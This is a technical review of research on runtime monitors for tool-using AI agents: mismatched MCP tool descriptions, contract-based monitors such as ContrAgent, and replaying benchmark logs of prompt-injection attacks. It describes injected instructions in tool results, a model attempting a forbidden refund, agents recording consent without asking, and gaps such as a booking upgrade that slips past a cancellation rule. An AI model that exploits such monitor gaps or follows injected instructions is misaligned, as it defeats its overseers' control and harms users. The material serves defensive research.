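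The sample also favours DCIChecker in comparisons with other software, because DCIChecker had flagged 192 of the 197 known mismatches. MCPDiff, an earlier checker that the researchers rebuilt from its published description, found 90 of the 197, but the test contains almost no mismatches that MCPDiff would find and DCIChecker would miss. On the synthetic pairs, which don't have this bias, DCIChecker found 263 of 280 mismatches and MCPDiff found 112. DCIChecker was weakest on ambiguous descriptions, where it found 26 of 40.

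### What a mismatch can lead to

Shi and colleagues describe eight real tools whose code they inspected by hand. They didn't run the tools against live services, so the examples show what the code makes possible and not what has happened to users. They include:

- a tool described as a local weather forecast that looks up exchange rates, so an agent that asks about rain gets currency data
- a database tool described as executing queries "safely" that runs any command without checks and saves the changes
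- a tool described as saving generated code to a file that also makes the file executable
- a PDF converter described as local that uploads the document to an outside service
- a tool described as repeating a message that adds a secret key from the server's settings to its reply

The most consequential example may be a trading tool. Its description mentions a prompt that requires the user's approval, but the code submits the order directly to the exchange. An agent might not ask the user for approval because it expects the tool to do so.

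The developer may instead have been describing a prompt shown by the host, since the Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts ask users to confirm operations. The description would be accurate for a host that asks, but the protocol only recommends such prompts, and a host that doesn't ask would let the order go through without approval. Whether the user is asked therefore depends on a third layer, the host, and can't be determined from the tool's description and code alone.

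### Faults in formats and registration

A tool can also fail because its interface doesn't match the software around it. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, examined 407 MCP-related bug reports that developers had closed, and assigned 419 labels to them. Five groups, with 47 labels between them, concern the format of a tool's inputs and outputs or its registration:

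| Group | Labels | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool registration | 16 | The code exists, but the server registers it under a wrong name or schema, or twice |
| Parameter schema and types | 14 | The declared parameters differ from the inputs the tool receives |
| Argument parsing | 7 | Different components expect different argument structures |
| Response format | 7 | The tool returns fields or data types that the recipient can't interpret |
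| Tool discovery | 3 | The server registers the tool correctly, but the client doesn't list it |

In one report, a tool appeared twice because a developer had added a new way of registering it without removing the old one. In another, nobody had edited the tools, but a host update made every tool schema on a server invalid by dropping support for a schema feature they all used. This is the same kind of regression as a prompt that stops working with a new model.

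A result can also be unusable even when its format is valid. One server returned 1,536 numbers with every stored fact, which increased its responses from about 5,000 tokens to more than 250,000. Taraghi and colleagues surveyed 41 practitioners. Two thirds of those who answered the question had encountered faults in handling tool responses, more than for any other type of fault. They were more worried about faults in discovery and registration, which 32 percent of those who rated them called critical.

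This taxonomy has no group specifically for descriptions that misstate what a tool does, even though DCIChecker flagged more than a thousand tools for mismatched functions. The two studies used different collections of servers, but the way people notice faults is probably the bigger reason. People report an invalid schema because it produces an error message, but they have no reason to file a bug report about a weather tool that quietly stores their queries.

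### Checks at registration, after changes and during use

Shi and colleagues recommend that developers update descriptions along with the code, disclose side effects and claim only features that exist. They also propose that registries, the catalogues where people find MCP servers, check tools before publishing them. They didn't test these measures, but a check at registration looks worthwhile because a registry could deal with 60 percent of the cases by contacting the maintainers of 183 servers, and few of the reports would be false alarms.

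However, such a check covers only the code as it was that day. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent test inputs to 59 real tools over eleven weeks while keeping the version numbers fixed, and the responses of seven tools changed. A changed response doesn't necessarily make the description false, but a registry can't assume that a tool with the same version number still behaves as it did at registration.

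Their software stores a trusted tool's responses and later repeats some of the inputs to check that the responses still match. In an experiment with an agent, this reduced the number of tasks corrupted by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9. The software always accepted two of the altered tools because none of its test inputs triggered the change. It also can't detect side effects that leave the response unchanged, so it would accept the weather tool whether or not the code reported the user's query.

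Running DCIChecker whenever someone edits a tool, its description or a function it calls would catch many mismatches earlier. Each check takes two model calls per tool, or three if the answers differ. But an update to an outside library or a remote service may change the tool's behaviour without triggering the check, and DCIChecker doesn't read library code in any case.

The libraries it skips include the official SDKs, which have their own mismatches. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two of the SDKs with the protocol's rules and confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK. For example, the protocol limits one field to numbers between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK accepted 1,001. The protocol's official test suite found none of these gaps, and all 42 applicable checks passed. Every server built on an SDK inherits its gaps unless the server's developer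 adds separate checks.

Since July 2026, servers have been able to specify how long a client may store their list of tools. Even if a developer updates a tool and its description together, a client with a stored list could keep giving the model the old description until the list expires. Servers can notify clients of a change, but only those that have subscribed.

Another approach, *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026), compares every call with a stored contract that specifies the tool's name, version, inputs, permissions and permitted side effects. In a test with invented cases, it detected all 35 unsafe calls and blocked none of the ten safe ones. But it relies on what the caller declares about side effects and can't check what the tool's code does. If a tool declared as read-only starts writing to a database, the declarations still match and the call passes. Structured labels for side effects,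 which Shi and colleagues also propose, have a similar weakness. MCP already has optional labels of this kind, and its rules require clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server.

A host's restrictions apply even if a tool's description is false. A host could run the weather tool in an isolated environment that allows connections only to the forecast service. The tool could still answer the question about Lyon, but the environment would block its report to a separate analytics service. A host that asks the user before every order would also protect the trading tool's users, even if the tool's own code doesn't ask.

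## ContrAgent: compiling rules into a monitor of an agent's tool calls

A restriction in the host works even if a tool's description is false, but somebody has to state precisely what it should allow. For the refund agent, suppose approval must come before any refund, no refund may exceed 42 dollars, and the policy service that grants approval must supply valid authorisations. The agent controls the first two conditions but not the third. ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026, turns requirements like these into a runtime monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. The monitor checks calls without a language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

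Two of the three authors work for a company called Sponsio Labs, and one of those two also works at the University of California, Berkeley. Their software began as a version of Sponsio's open-source monitor, so the company has an interest in the results.

### From a tool call to true-or-false tests

ContrAgent records a session as a trace with one position for each action by the agent. At each position, ordinary code evaluates a fixed set of true-or-false tests. Some tests check a fact, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or whether a result matches a pattern. Others compare a number, such as the amount of a refund or the number of calls so far, with a limit.

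The refund policy needs four tests:

| Test | True if | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| refund | The agent calls the refund tool | Agent |
| within limit | The amount is at most 42 dollars | Agent |
| approved | The policy service's reply grants approval | Surroundings |
| invalid | The reply lacks a correctly formatted authorisation number | Surroundings |

The contract's assumption may use only tests about the surroundings. In this example, the assumption is that "invalid" is never true. The guarantee may use both kinds of test.

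The choice of tests limits what the monitor can detect. If the agent gets approval for order A and then refunds order B, these four tests give the same results as for a proper refund. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves that when two histories require different verdicts, no monitor that observes the same thing in both can judge both correctly. The shop would need a fifth test that compares the order number in the refund call with the approved one. ContrAgent has such a test, but someone has to think of using it.

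### From a rule to an automaton

In temporal logic, the guarantee is

((¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund) ∧ G(refund → within limit)

where U means "until" and G means "always". The first half allows either no refund at all or none until approval, and the second half sets the limit. ContrAgent uses a version of temporal logic for finite traces, because every session ends.

A standard construction turns such a formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trace one position at a time. Some states are accepting, which means that a session ending there satisfies the rule. The guarantee needs three states:

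| Current state | Approval arrives | Refund up to $42 | Refund above $42 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Failed | Failed | Yes |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Failed | Yes |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | No |

Any other action leaves the state unchanged. The assumption has its own automaton, which moves from "intact" to "broken" at the first invalid reply and stays there.

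ContrAgent combines the two into one verdict. The contract is IDLE if the assumption has failed for good, FAIL if the assumption is still possible but the guarantee has failed for good, and ACTIVE otherwise. Three short traces produce the three verdicts:

| Trace | Action | Guarantee | Assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy service approves, valid number | Approved | Intact | ACTIVE |
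| 1 | Refund of $40 | Approved | Intact | ACTIVE |
| 2 | Policy service approves, valid number | Approved | Intact | ACTIVE |
| 2 | Refund of $50 | Failed | Intact | FAIL |
| 3 | Policy service approves, no number | Approved | Broken | IDLE |
| 3 | Refund of $50 | Failed | Broken | IDLE |

The first trace is compliant, but in the second the agent breaks its guarantee. If the session is live, ContrAgent blocks the refund and sends the agent a message naming the contract it would have broken and, where possible, what to do instead. It also removes the rejected call from its trace, so the agent can still refund 40 dollars. Ferrando points out that a monitor that treats a blocked attempt as a lasting violation may later reject valid requests.

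The third trace is a recorded session, which ContrAgent can check as well as live ones. Because the policy service broke the assumption, the overpayment doesn't count against the agent. In a live session, ContrAgent could withhold the invalid reply from the agent, though it couldn't undo anything the service had already done.

By these definitions, the order of the two breaches does not affect the final verdict on a recording. If the agent overpaid first and the service sent an invalid reply an hour later, the verdict would still change from FAIL to IDLE, because the contract binds the agent only in sessions where the assumption holds throughout. A shop that wants the 42-dollar limit to apply even when the service breaks the assumption should put the limit in a separate contract without an assumption.

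In practice, ContrAgent keeps only the part of each formula that the rest of the session still has to satisfy, rather than building the complete automata. Once approval has arrived, for example, only the limit remains. The work for each call therefore doesn't grow with the length of the session. However, ContrAgent reports a failure only when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", which can happen after failure has already become unavoidable.

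### Why an unmet duty stays pending

The rule that every refund must eventually be followed by a message has an automaton with two states, "nothing owed" and "message owed". A refund moves the automaton from "nothing owed", which is an accepting state, to "message owed", which is not. A message would move it back, so the contract stays ACTIVE however long the agent goes without sending one. By contrast, no later action leads out of the "failed" state in the earlier automaton.

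When the session is about to end, ContrAgent lists the pending duties and prompts the agent to carry them out. If the agent doesn't, the verdict becomes FAIL. A shop that can't wait that long could require the message to be the agent's next action. ContrAgent would then reject any other action the agent tried first.

### Two rules that conflict only after a refund

ContrAgent checks its library of contracts for conflicts before using it. It combines all the assumptions and guarantees into one formula, adds basic facts of arithmetic, such as that a count can't be both at most five and above seven, and looks for a trace that satisfies the formula. If no trace exists, it lists the smallest sets of contracts that can't be satisfied together. It reports a set as a conflict only if the contracts' assumptions can all hold at once, because contracts that never apply at the same time do no harm.

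This test can miss a conflict that depends on an avoidable event, such as the earlier one between a duty to send a message after every refund and a duty to stay silent after it:

- G(refund → F message)
- G(refund → G ¬message)

F means "eventually". An agent can satisfy the first rule by sending a message after each refund and the second by sending none. The second rule's automaton has three states: "free to write", "must stay silent" after a refund, and "silence broken" if a message follows. Running both automata side by side gives four combined states that the agent can reach:

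| Combined state | After a refund | After a message | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed, free to write (start) | Message owed, must stay silent | No change | Yes |
| Message owed, must stay silent | No change | Nothing owed, silence broken | No |
| Nothing owed, silence broken | Message owed, silence broken | No change | No |
| Message owed, silence broken | No change | Nothing owed, silence broken | No |

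Only the start state is accepting, and no path leads back to it after a refund. The library test still passes, because a session without refunds stays in the start state. To find the conflict, the shop could add the condition "F refund", which requires a refund at some point, and run the test again. It would have to do this for every event that triggers a rule, and for combinations of events if a conflict needs more than one.

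ContrAgent wouldn't detect the conflict promptly during a session either, because it tracks each contract separately. After the refund, both contracts are ACTIVE. If the agent tries to send the message, the second contract blocks it. At the end of the session, ContrAgent prompts the agent to send the missing message, which it would block again.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) describes a global monitor that follows all the rules together and detects a conflict as soon as they can no longer all be satisfied. In this case, it would report the conflict at the refund. The disadvantage is that the number of combined states can multiply with every added rule. Separate contracts also make it easier to report which one failed.

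### Results on four benchmarks

The first benchmark, SOPBench, tests agents on written procedures in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each field:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
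| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The two alternatives prevented most forbidden tasks but also stopped many permitted ones. With ten or more constraints in a procedure, the prompted model completed only 18 percent of permitted tasks, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them. But on procedures with one or two constraints, the agent completed 78 percent with ContrAgent and 93 percent without it, a loss that does not show up in the averages. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt prevented only 45 percent of forbidden tasks and ContrAgent prevented 98 percent, although the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks.

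The researchers also ran the SOPBench contracts over recorded sessions from 23 models. The contracts raised false alarms in under 1 percent of safe sessions for 19 of the models, and in 4.5 percent at worst. But they caught only 75.1 percent of the 5,435 unsafe sessions, and just 54.7 percent of the 95 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Perfecting the most influential test raised the overall figure to only 75.4 percent, so the researchers attribute the misses to violations that no contract covers. These results are hard to reconcile with the 98 percent in live use, so anyone deploying the contracts would be wise to plan for the lower figure.

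The second benchmark, AgentDojo, hides an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar entries and other tool results. ContrAgent blocks calls whose target, such as an email recipient, came from a tool result and isn't on a list of legitimate targets. Across 22 models, this reduced successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8 percent. For GPT-4o, the researchers compared it with published results for other defences:

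| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | none |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
| Classifier for injected text | 7.95% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
| Model that prunes the list of tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |

Pruning the tools stopped more attacks than ContrAgent did, with at least as many tasks completed, so ContrAgent's advantage is speed. ContrAgent's list of legitimate targets also came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real shop would not have. Another version cut successful attacks to 0.79 percent, but its contracts came from the attacks it was tested on. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call, such as those that only distracted the agent or changed its written answer.

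ContrAgent scored 91.8 percent on R-Judge, the collection of 571 agent records, compared with 74.4 percent for GPT-4o and about 89 percent for people. These are F₁ scores, which combine precision and recall. Another system, AgentAuditor, scored higher but needs a large model as a judge.

The fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, normally checks only whether a customer-service task ends with the right data in the database. ContrAgent added 37 rules about the steps the agent takes during the task. GPT-4.1 completed 52.6 percent of retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 46.5 percent without breaking a rule. In the telecoms tasks, 46 percent of o4-mini's successful sessions included an action the agent took before looking up the customer's data usage. These figures use ContrAgent's definition of a violation, so they don't measure how many violations it misses or reports wrongly.

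The checks themselves were fast on all four benchmarks, with medians between 0.04 and 0.59 milliseconds.

### Agent-C, MENTOR and Soteria

Three other systems enforce formal rules on tool calls but intervene at different points.

**Agent-C checks a call before the model has finished its turn.** Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, translate rules such as "authenticate before looking up an order" into first-order logic. A solver then checks whether the session can still satisfy every rule if the proposed call is made. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. Open models can restart from the beginning of the call, but commercial models have to process the whole prompt again.

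Agent-C can also look up facts in the shop's database. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its system prompt forbade it. Agent-C compared the payment methods and blocked the refund.

**MENTOR also suggests what to do next.** *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) treats a session as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines the results. The software works out in advance which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would help fulfil a duty. When it blocks a call, it proposes a permitted one. Without an alternative, a blocked agent may get stuck. Under DynaGuard, which uses a model as judge, one agent had 50 calls in a row blocked. MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is unfulfilled, up to a limit on the number of calls.

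**Soteria checks a plan before the agent calls any tool.** In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its plan as a small program with branches. Dafny, a program verifier, checks that every path obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. The agent has eight attempts to repair a faulty plan. A monitor then checks each tool call, because the agent may depart from the plan or may never have produced one that passes in full.

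All three teams tested retail and airline customer service:

| System and model | Measure | Retail, without → with | Airline, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Completed without a violation | 76.5% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini | Successful in five runs out of five | 21% → 40% | 34% → 61% |
| Soteria, GPT-5.4 mini | Completed without a violation | 20.2% → 35.1% | 34.0% → 60.0% |
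| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Completed without a violation | 46.5% → 90.4% | 52.0% → 88.0% |

The table can't be used to rank the systems because the measures, rules and task versions differ. It suggests that guidance helps agents finish their work, but Soteria's lead over other monitors may be smaller than its best results imply. In five repeated airline tests with GPT-5.4 mini and only three planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, averaged 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Planning is also expensive. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without it.

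Soteria's verified plans did little by themselves to prevent violations. In the airline tests with GPT-5.4 mini, 74 percent of sessions had no violations with unverified plans and 80 percent had none with verified ones. Adding the monitor raised the share to 100 percent.

The three designs would also expose the conflict over messages after a refund earlier than ContrAgent does. If both rules were in the same specification, Agent-C's solver would find no acceptable way to continue after a refund, MENTOR would mark the refund as unsafe, and Dafny would reject every plan that includes one. The shop's agent would then refuse all refunds, and somebody would still need to trace the refusals to the two rules.

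### Who checks the translation and the labels?

Agent-C and Soteria both report 100 percent conformance in their tests. Their monitors block any call that would break a formula, so a session judged by the same formulas is almost certain to conform. The result shows that the enforcement works, but not that the formulas express the company's policy.

One of Soteria's own examples shows the gap. An airline lets customers cancel business-class bookings but restricts other cancellations. An unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it, which He and colleagues call a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their published formula for cancellations requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class, insurance or another valid ground, and a check that no flight has been flown. An agent could upgrade the booking, look it up again, run the check and cancel.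 The published rules on cancellations and changes don't appear to forbid that sequence, so the session could count as fully conformant.

People review the translations. In ContrAgent, a language model drafts each formula and another step turns it back into English for a person to read. Soteria's team went through each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. They still had to correct wrong formulas and add missing ones when they later audited the results. A shop could repeat that audit on its own sessions, but it would need people who know the policy to judge those sessions without relying on the formulas.

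MENTOR uses language models for much of this review. One model translates the manual, a second writes test sessions and labels them as compliant or not, and a third settles disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the models doesn't prove the translation correct. The translation's quality also depends heavily on which model writes it. In one set of office tasks, an agent running on Gemma 4 succeeded in all three runs on 75 percent of tasks when Claude Opus 5 had written the rules, but on only 55 percent when Qwen3.8 had. Without a monitor, the same agent succeeded in all five runs on 51 percent of tasks, so the poorer translation brought little or no benefit.

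Kamath and colleagues found that rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same as their handwritten ones: 100 percent conformance and 42.11 percent of tasks completed. The equal completion rate is encouraging, but it comes from a test of one small model on one set of tasks. If conformance was measured against the generated rules themselves, the score couldn't reveal a mistranslation.

A correct formula can still give the wrong result if the facts it uses are wrong. MENTOR has a language model, the labeler, read free text such as the customer's request and assign labels that the formulas can use. In one set of tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, an agent running on Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 80 percent of tasks. With the same formulas but five open models that had no special training for labeling, this fell to between 2 and 7 percent. With no monitor, the agent succeeded in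 all five runs on 33 percent of tasks. A small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels reached 68 percent, so labeling doesn't require a large model, but a shop should test the labeler separately from the rules.

Benchmarks can have the same kind of gap. Anand and colleagues found that the scoring program of SOP-Bench, a different benchmark from SOPBench, does not check the inputs to tool calls. In 68 percent of the patient-registration runs scored as successful for an unguarded Qwen3 agent, the agent had registered a patient with details that contradicted its own lookups.

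Approval is especially easy to record wrongly. Agent-C's tests represent a customer's consent with a tool that the agent calls to record that the customer has agreed. An agent that called this tool without asking the customer would satisfy a rule requiring consent, so the solver would not flag it. Ferrando warns that a model saying something is approved is not evidence that it is. For refunds, the shop could have its application record consent when the customer presses a button, and prevent the agent from writing that record.

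## Recorded agent runs: what a monitor can detect from the log

A monitor can enforce a rule about consent only if something records the consent. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that public collections of agent runs seldom contain such a record. They checked only runs that other researchers had logged, using MonPoly, an existing program that, like ContrAgent, checks a trace against temporal-logic formulas. Replaying a logged run shows whether a monitor would have raised an alarm, but not what the agent would have done next if the monitor had blocked its call.

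The logs came from three collections:

- AgentDojo, the benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in emails and other tool results. The main figures come from 6,803 runs of GPT-4o, in the version of May 2024.
- STAC, which has 483 attacks. Each is a chain of tool calls that look harmless one by one and lead to a harmful last step.
- R-Judge, the 571 labelled records on which Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent.

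### Five rules that look for an earlier approval

The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action. The collections use different tools, so a script classifies each tool by the words in its name.

| Rule | Risky action | Some of the words that identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive | Deleting or cancelling something | delete, remove, cancel |
| Teardown | Switching off a protection | disable, deactivate, bypass |
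| Financial | Moving or committing money | send_money, transfer, purchase |
| Export | Sending data to someone | send_email, share, upload |
| Actuation | Changing settings or operating a device | set_, execute, update_ |

The first rule is G(destructive → once approved). G means "always", and "once" means "at this step or some earlier one". The other four rules have the same form. An approval is any call whose tool name contains a word such as "confirm", "approve" or "consent".

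Chain 395 in STAC has four calls: search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The script drops the first two because they only read data, then turns the third into an approval and the fourth into a destructive action. The approval comes first, as the rule requires, so MonPoly raises no alarm. The script reduces Chain 0 to a single event, an export with no approval before it, so MonPoly raises an alarm.

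Every chain in STAC is an attack, so the monitor missed one by not flagging chain 395. The log contains a call to a tool with "confirm" in its name, but that doesn't show that a person confirmed anything. The converted log also omits what the approval was for, so any approval in a chain satisfies the rule for every later risky action in that chain.

### Detection and false alarms

| Collection | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
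|---|---|---|
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | STAC has no harmless runs |
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate on AgentDojo is wide, from 22.0 to 37.8 percent, because there are only 123 benign runs. Results were similar for other models. Across the 22 models with AgentDojo runs, the rules flagged between 48.4 and 91.7 percent of successful attacks and between 16.7 and 34.8 percent of benign runs.

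In a working system, these rates would produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are usually rare. If one session in a hundred contained a successful attack, then in 10,000 sessions the monitor would flag about 70 of the 100 attacks and about 2,900 of the harmless sessions, so only about one alarm in 42 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using the five rules to choose which sessions a person should review, not to block calls.

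Programming errors in the monitor did not affect the STAC figure, since three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same 347 chains. But all four read the same converted log, so their agreement can't confirm that the script sorted the tools correctly. The paper attributes the 136 unflagged chains to final actions outside the five kinds, such as calendar changes. That can't explain all of them, because the unflagged chain 395 ends in a deletion.

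The rules did poorly on R-Judge, and the researchers conclude that monitors of this type can't detect most of its unsafe records, because the harm lies in what a text means, as with bad advice or a leaked secret. ContrAgent's monitor, which can also match patterns in the text of results, caught most of the unsafe records in the same set and raised few false alarms, which suggests that this conclusion is too broad. The poor result is probably due more to the use of five general rules than to a limit of monitors in general.

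### Banking and travel

The averages hide large differences between the four kinds of work in AgentDojo:

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack messages | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Email, calendar and files | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the rules catch nearly every attack because they flag nearly everything. Customers ask a banking agent to pay bills, which takes the same kind of call an attacker needs to steal money. In travel, few calls move money or send data, so the rules raise few alarms, true or false. One of the travel attacks tries to make the agent reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris. The financial rule's word list includes "book_" but not "reserve", which may explain some of the missed attacks.

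Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable, because about 27 of the replay's 123 "benign" runs were probably attacker goals given as user requests, such as sending as much money as possible to an attacker's account. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also runs the attacker goals alone, as if the user had asked for them. The two lists total 124, which matches the 123 benign runs plus one that the replay left out because it had no usable tool calls. The numbers also match for each kind of task.

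The published totals don't show how many of the 36 alarms were for such requests. The monitor flagged about 9 percent of ordinary tasks if it flagged all of those requests, and about 38 percent if it flagged none of them. The rate for banking is high in either case, because at least ten of its 15 or 16 ordinary tasks must have set off an alarm.

### Sorting tools by their names

The script that sorts the tools is itself a layer, and an early version contradicted the logs without producing an error message. Its list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge". Those letters also occur in "slack", so the script treated all 595 calls to invite_user_to_slack or remove_user_from_slack as approvals, and the rules raised no alarms for the rest of the run after such a call. Correcting this raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3 to 63.9 percent. A second correction stopped the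 script from treating tools that only list past transactions as payments. Together, the two changes raised overall detection from 61.6 to 70.1 percent and lowered alarms on benign runs from 31.7 to 29.3 percent.

The corrected script still mislabels some tools, and it agreed fully with the researchers' hand labels on 47 of 54. Using the hand labels for those 54 tools raised detection to 79.9 percent, but it also raised alarms on benign runs to 43.9 percent. The script misses some risky tools, which partly explains why the headline false-alarm rate is not higher. A team that improved only its labels would get more correct alarms and more false ones.

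### How early the alarms came

In 1,012 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (52.4 percent), the first alarm came before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In 342 attacks (17.7 percent) it came at that call, and in 577 (29.9 percent) there was no alarm.

The user's own task probably triggered some of these early alarms. If a customer asks the agent to pay a bill and an attacker's instruction then leads to a second payment, the financial rule flags the first payment too. The study counts that flag as an early warning, although a person reviewing the call would find nothing wrong with it.

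In STAC, only 11.8 percent of the chains set off an alarm before the last step and 61.5 percent at the last step, because the collection is designed to put the harm at the end.

An alarm at the harmful call comes in time to stop it if the monitor checks each call before it runs, as ContrAgent does, but too late if the monitor reads the log afterwards. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that the company's own monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the monitoring identifies a concern.

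### Why a rule about history became a rule about actions

None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an approval, so "once approved" is false at every step. The rule G(risky → once approved) is then equivalent to G(¬risky), or "never take a risky action". A list of forbidden words in tool names would have given the same verdicts without temporal logic. This is the study's main finding, and it explains why detection and false alarms rise and fall together.

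The monitor's contract assumes that every approval appears in the log, but the log's contract doesn't guarantee this. Neither the monitor nor the log is defective. AgentDojo was designed to measure whether attacks succeed, which doesn't require recording approvals.

A better search wouldn't find approvals in the AgentDojo logs, because the user never gets a turn to respond to what the agent proposes. Each run has exactly one user message, which sets the task, and the agent then works alone. STAC has several user messages per chain. A search of tool names alone found approvals in six of its 483 chains. A strict search of what users wrote found permission in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only three.

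Kekatos and colleagues applied the same search to 1,980 runs from *τ-bench* (2024) to check whether approvals are simply hard to find. *τ-bench* is a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before it makes a change.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with permission before the change or harmful step | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

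Logs can contain approvals if the user has a chance to give them. The agent changed data, which requires permission, in 88.7 percent of the τ-bench runs, and the search found prior permission in about 59 percent of those. In the others, the agent may have broken the policy, or the customer may have agreed in words that the search didn't recognise. A monitor would have to tell these cases apart before it could block anything. τ-bench also has no attacks, so it can't show how many the rules would catch. The researchers most want a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

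All three attack collections record the order of the calls but not their times, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with a time limit. In one log, a user gives consent for an export at hour 0, and the consent is valid for 24 hours. MonPoly accepts an export at hour 12 and flags an identical one at hour 48. The user consents again at hour 50, and MonPoly accepts an export at hour 60. The example shows that the software can apply such a rule, but it isn't evidence of how often real agents act on expired consent, because the researchers wrote both the rule and the log.

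### Where the payee came from

The AgentDojo logs contain one kind of history that a rule can use. For example, two banking runs make the same three calls: read_inbox, get_transactions and send_money. In the first, the agent pays a supplier whose account number appears in the list of past transactions. In the second, it pays an account number that appears only in an email, where an attacker put it. The final call looks ordinary in both runs, so a rule has to check the earlier steps to tell them apart.

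The researchers narrowed the financial rule to flag a transfer only if the payee had not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data, and the export rule to flag an email only if the recipient was not already in the user's contacts, calendar or similar records. The table compares each single rule with its narrower version. The banking figures are lower than the earlier ones because they leave out the other four rules.

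| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Workspace: any email or other export | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| Workspace: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

The payee rule nearly halves the false alarms and gives up about a tenth of the detections. The gain from the recipient rule is two runs. Over the recorded runs of all the models, the narrower rules removed 75 alarms from 700 benign banking runs (about 11 percent) and 37 from 1,376 benign workspace runs (about 3 percent). The paper reports that these reductions are highly significant and that no run changed in the other direction. But a narrower rule can only remove alarms, so only the size of the reduction is informative.

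The benefit is smaller when a team uses all the rules together, as it normally would, because a run that no longer sets off the payment rule may still set off another. Over the four kinds of task, the two narrower rules reduced alarms on benign runs from 29.0 to 24.2 percent, while detection fell from 69.9 to 69.4 percent.

The payee rule also flags any first payment to a new supplier, even a legitimate one. The researchers propose that the agent ask the user to confirm each new payee. That would be sensible, but a monitor could enforce it only if the log recorded the confirmation.

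### A log with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. They name the fields without defining each one. For the shop's agent, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Example: refund for a 40-dollar lamp |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 3 December 2026, 14:32 |
| actor | The refund agent |
| tool | The refund tool |
| action | Financial |
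| object | Order 1187 |
| recipient | The card that paid for the order |
| source | The order database, which supplied the card details |
| approval_id | Approval 52 |
| session_id | Session 9 |
| state_before | Delivered and paid |
| state_after | Refunded |
| trust_domain | The shop's own systems |

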